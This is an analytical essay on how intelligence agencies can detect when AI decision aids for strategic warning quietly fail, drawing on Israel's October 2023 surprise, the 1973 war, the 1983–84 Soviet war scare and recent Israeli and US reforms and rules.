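An aid can pass every test and still get worse once an agency relies on it, because the adversary or the supply of intelligence changes. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a paper on military decision aids, warns that operators cannot always see such a decline. Its example is models of shopping, traffic and supply chains, which began to fail in 2020 when the pandemic changed people's habits. A retailer could find the problem quickly by comparing forecasts with sales, but a warning staff has no comparable check, because a quiet week looks the same whether or not the aid is working.

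### Judgements before and after the output

An agency can expose a failing aid by having analysts write down a probability before they see its output and another afterwards. The agency then has three forecasts for each question, and for small events such as missile tests, it can score all three within weeks. Suppose the average squared error over 100 questions is 0.12 for the analysts' first estimates, 0.10 for the aid and 0.14 for the analysts' final estimates. Using the aid has made the analysts less accurate, perhaps because they double-count evidence that the aid also used. An agency that scored only the aid would think it was helping, because its own forecasts are more accurate than the analysts'.

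The record of analysts' first estimates becomes less informative as they get to know the aid. After a few months they may guess what it will forecast and write that down as their own estimate. The agency could check for this by withholding the aid from some analysts for a week at a time. Analysts are also most likely to skip the first estimate in a crisis, when they have the least time and the agency most needs the record.

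### A log of dismissed signals

*7 October—The Unlearning of the Lessons of 1973* (Bar, 2024) recounts how Yoel Ben Porat, a former head of Unit 8200, looked after the 1973 war for raw reports that had contradicted the Israeli conception. He found that officers had judged most of these reports unreliable and so had never filed them, which made the conception look better supported than it was. Bar heard this from Ben Porat in 1980, so it is one officer's recollection, but it illustrates a danger that software could largely remove. An aid can keep every report it ranks low, along with the score and the date.

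Someone still has to read the log. Suppose the aid ranks 10,000 reports a week as unimportant, and five of them matter. A reviewer who reads 200 at random has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. If the aid made the same mistake every week, the reviewer would almost certainly notice within a year. Random reading can therefore expose a repeated mistake, but it would probably miss the signals before a particular attack.

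Reviewers could do better by first narrowing the log to reports that match a step in a known enemy plan or come from a source that has been right before. If that left 400 reports, including all five important ones, a random sample of 200 would include at least one of the five about 97 per cent of the time. But narrowing the log requires knowing roughly what to look for, and a reviewer who shares the analysts' conception may read an important report and dismiss it again.

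The log should also list sources that have stopped reporting. Bar writes that before the October 2023 attack, Hamas disabled cameras on observation towers and three observation balloons stopped working. Such losses were on the Israeli army's traditional list of war indicators. The division guarding the border knew about the losses but raised no alert and postponed the repairs until after the holiday.

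Finally, the log should include the questions people ask the aid. Probasco and colleagues expect people to use general-purpose language models for tasks that nobody has tested them on. A reviewer who found officers asking a translation assistant for the probability of war could intervene before anyone relied on the answer.

### Control of the threshold

The people who investigate false alarms have a good reason to want fewer of them, so they should not set the alert threshold alone. Suppose an aid starts by catching 90 per cent of attacks. After each run of false alarms, they raise the threshold slightly, and the aid then misses 15 per cent of the attacks it would otherwise have caught. After five such changes it catches only 40 per cent, although none of the changes seemed drastic.

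An official outside the warning unit could control the threshold and require a dated reason for every change, with an estimate of the attacks the aid would miss as a result. That official should compare each proposed change with the original setting as well as the latest one. A new version of the model that gives lower scores to the same evidence can have the same effect as a higher threshold, so the official should rerun a fixed set of test files after every update.

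An outsider who would share the blame for a missed attack but never has to investigate an alarm may set the threshold too low. The staff may then close alarms without reading them, which in effect raises the threshold without any record of the change. The owner could detect this by checking how long each alarm stays open and what the staff do about it.

### A second aid and a limit on alarms

Two aids that use different data can expose each other's mistakes. Israeli signals intelligence used to follow an enemy's routine tactical communications and raise an alert when their volume or pattern changed. According to Bar, this method fell into disuse because the army had so many intercepts of greater value that it seemed unnecessary. He thinks it would probably have given clear warning in 2023. Bar has the benefit of hindsight, but the case illustrates why an agency might keep a source that usually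 adds nothing, since it may be right on the rare occasion when it contradicts the others.

If two independent aids each raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet weeks, they will disagree in about 9.5 per cent of them, or roughly five weeks a year for each adversary. Leaders who receive every disagreement may get used to choosing the more convenient answer. It would be better for an analyst to investigate each disagreement first and tell leaders which evidence caused it. Agreement is less informative, because aids with different inputs may still have learned from the same past wars.

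The agency can also rule that an alarm may prompt a check of the evidence but may not by itself change the readiness of forces. This leaves time to find a mistake before the adversary sees a response. But it also allows one officer to stop a correct alarm, as the Gaza Division's intelligence officer did with V's warning. To reduce that risk, the agency could set a deadline for deciding on each alarm, send a copy of the alarm to a second headquarters, and require anyone who rejects it to record what evidence would change their mind. In September 2023, a 24-hour deadline would have forced a decision on V's warning before the holiday, though that decision might still have been wrong.

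### Several explanations, each with two weights

These arrangements help an agency find an aid's mistakes, but leaders may still receive a single confident forecast. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed a different form of forecast in its 1990 report on the Soviet war scare. In a May 1984 estimate, American analysts had dismissed the Soviet fear of attack as propaganda. The national intelligence officer for warning then listed many facts suggesting that the fear was real, in a memorandum that the CIA's director forwarded to the president. In their August estimate, the analysts again dismissed the fear as propaganda, in almost the same words.

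The board wanted the estimate itself to state each major explanation in full and give it the two weights mentioned in connection with Cuba, one for its probability and one for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. The board made clear that it was not asking for competing teams or more dissenting opinions, and it did not want estimates to come from a "governmental debating society".

The table applies the method to three explanations adapted from the board's report, using invented figures. An aid could produce its output in the same form.

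| Explanation of Soviet behaviour | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda to slow the American military build-up, without real fear | 55% | 2 | 1.1 |
| A Kremlin power struggle in which leaders exaggerated the threat, without real fear | 30% | 3 | 0.9 |
| Real fear of an American first strike | 15% | 100 | 15 |

A leader who saw only the first column of figures would probably plan for propaganda. The last column gives a strong reason to take precautions against the third explanation, even though that explanation is probably wrong. Here the precaution would be restraint, such as changing exercises that Moscow could mistake for preparations to attack.

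A language model could draft the explanations and list the reports that fit each one badly. For example, secret orders to KGB officers to look for American war preparations are hard to explain as propaganda, because propaganda needs an audience. Officials should set the harm figures themselves, because those depend on what the country values and what losses it can bear.

One difficulty with the method is that explanations can overlap, in which case their probabilities need not add up to 100 per cent. The board's own second explanation left open whether Soviet leaders had really changed their thinking, so it overlapped with the third. The table avoids this by specifying "without real fear". Another difficulty is that a very large harm figure can outweigh almost any evidence. Even if the probability of real fear were only 2 per cent, that explanation would have the highest product. An aid that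 ranked every imaginable catastrophe this way would produce worst-case warnings every week. The products are therefore more useful for choosing modest precautions and deciding what to investigate than for deciding what to believe.

The method would also not help with an explanation that neither the analysts nor the aid had thought of. The board doubted that any simple reorganisation would get agencies to write estimates this way, and expected them to do so only if policymakers insisted on it.

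### Israel's devil's-advocate office

Israel tried a permanent source of dissent, which the board had rejected. Following the Agranat Commission's recommendations, military intelligence created a control unit to examine raw intelligence from a different viewpoint than its Research Division's. The unit became known as Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for "on the contrary".

The office had a difficult start. *Zero-Sum Intelligence*, Gendelman's essay on the office, retells a story from a history of Israeli intelligence. In one of the office's first studies, Haim Yavetz argued that Egypt had kept its military option and was misleading Israel about its intentions. The Research Division's staff rejected the study and attacked him personally. Shlomo Gazit, the director of military intelligence, angrily reminded them that they had dismissed the possibility of war in 1973. Yavetz's warning was probably mistaken,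 since Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979. But his colleagues did not know that, and their reaction would have discouraged a correct dissenter just as much.

By October 2023 the office had only two officers and could review only the Research Division's assessments, according to All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures*, citing Army Radio. Bar adds that the rank of the office's commander had fallen, and thinks the office had lost its relevance.

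The office did dissent, however. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report about a letter that the head of the office wrote two months after the attack. He recalled arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian Authority was recovering. He said he had made this argument in notes sent to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and at two intelligence meetings. The account is his own, but the army can check it against the notes.

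If the account is accurate, the office did its job and Israel was still surprised. One likely reason is that the warning, as reported, concerned Hamas's motives and not its method of attack. A minister could have accepted it and still expected another exchange of rockets. The evidence of a mass invasion was in Jericho Wall and in the reports of V and the border lookouts. Hanauer and Connell write that such dissenters had no place in any formal analytic process. There is no public report that the office saw V's comparison of the plan with Hamas's exercises, and the office's limited authority would have made that less likely. The two warnings together would have been much stronger than either alone.

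The second note also left little time, going out only 11 days before the attack. Recipients may also discount an office whose duty is to disagree, as Betts warned. Whether they should depends on the office's record, but nobody seems to have published how many of its earlier dissents were right. An agency could score such an office as it would an aid, by recording a probability with each dissent and checking it later.

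A language model could argue the opposite case every day at almost no cost. The Israeli experience suggests it would need raw reports from every unit, because an argument based only on finished assessments could miss evidence that analysts left out.

### What the Israeli army has changed

Military intelligence has since begun to enlarge the office. All Israel News reports that the office's authority now extends to all the directorate's units and that its head will be a brigadier general. The directorate is also reviving its open-source unit, recruiting more human sources and teaching more officers Arabic. Gendelman welcomes the stronger office but thinks it will have little influence while colleagues treat every dissent as a contest that one side must lose.

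The army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, also gave V a certificate at a conference of senior commanders on 4 October 2026, where he condemned "people-pleasing discourse" and the suppression of critical thinking, according to Israel National News' *IDF Chief* (2026). The award is weak evidence of how officers will treat the next dissenter, because it is easier to honour someone whose warning has come true than to protect an analyst whose warning may prove wrong.

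In a larger change, the army intends to depend less on warning. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says* reports that commanders will base readiness on what an enemy can do instead of what analysts think it intends. Several branches will review the threat scenarios every six months. The army has already more than doubled the forces assigned to readiness and reserve duties. This approach resembles the Agranat Commission's reasoning about a partial call-up in 1973, and it would limit the damage if an aid wrongly forecast peace.

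It would not have been enough in 2022, when commanders who knew of Jericho Wall thought Hamas incapable of carrying it out. Estimates of capability can be as wrong as estimates of intention, so the six-monthly reviews need to include evidence that the usual estimates leave out. Yehoshua (2026), in *This is the most important lesson the IDF learned from October 7*, similarly argues that the army's new surprise drills may omit the one scenario that nobody thought to practise. In *Early Warning Revisited*, Shapira (2025), a retired intelligence colonel, proposes that warning should also alert commanders when their own assumptions no longer fit the situation, and that analysts and commanders should do this work together. The study is on the army's website, but its proposals are not army policy.

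The army is expanding its use of AI. The Algemeiner's *The Future of War* (2025) reports that it is merging several computing and software units into an AI division. The division belongs to the communications and cyber-defence directorate, not to military intelligence. One of its officers told The Jerusalem Post that AI "will enter the worlds of detection and warning". He next wants to convert large numbers of videos into text and add them to the army's pool of information. On 7 October 2023 this might have helped officers recognise from social media where the attackers were. But it would also replace the original material with a transcript and leave analysts to search a pool, two practices that contributed to the earlier failure or drew criticism after it.

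In a Hebrew study, Tzachi Davidi, a reserve lieutenant colonel, argues that searchable platforms and AI had already increased military intelligence's output and speed but weakened responsibility and control. Some of the new reforms could have the same drawback. Israel National News' *The quiet revolution in Military Intelligence* (2026) reports that field commanders will receive intelligence only after others have processed and condensed it, to protect them from overload. That is sensible in battle, but someone needs to review what the processing removed. The published accounts of these reforms do not mention a log of dismissed signals or an independent owner for alarm thresholds.

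### What the rules require

American standards for written analysis already include part of the advisory board's idea. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to explain their uncertainty, distinguish evidence from assumptions and assess plausible alternatives, especially where an unlikely event could have serious consequences. It does not require them to separately weigh the harm of wrongly rejecting an alternative. Agencies must also evaluate their analytic products against the standards, but these evaluations examine what analysts wrote, so they can easily miss a warning that nobody wrote because an aid had ranked the evidence low.

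Defence rules deal with the software more directly. The US defence department's AI principles of 2020 call for testing systems within their defined uses throughout their lives, and NATO adopted similar wording in 2021. Probasco and colleagues describe the department's more detailed guidance as lengthy, and recommend extra scrutiny for aids that predict human behaviour. None of the three texts specifically requires a test for missed surprise attacks. An agency could therefore comply by measuring an aid's average accuracy, which shows almost nothing about whether the aid would miss such an attack. Newer or classified rules may be stricter.

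Oversight also depends on who has the duty to look for missed warnings. The national intelligence officer for warning challenged the prevailing view in 1984. Hanauer and Connell report that the director of national intelligence abolished the post in 2011 on the grounds that every analyst is responsible for strategic warning, although analysts receive little or no training in it. Likewise, if an agency makes every user responsible for reviewing an aid's log, nobody may read it.
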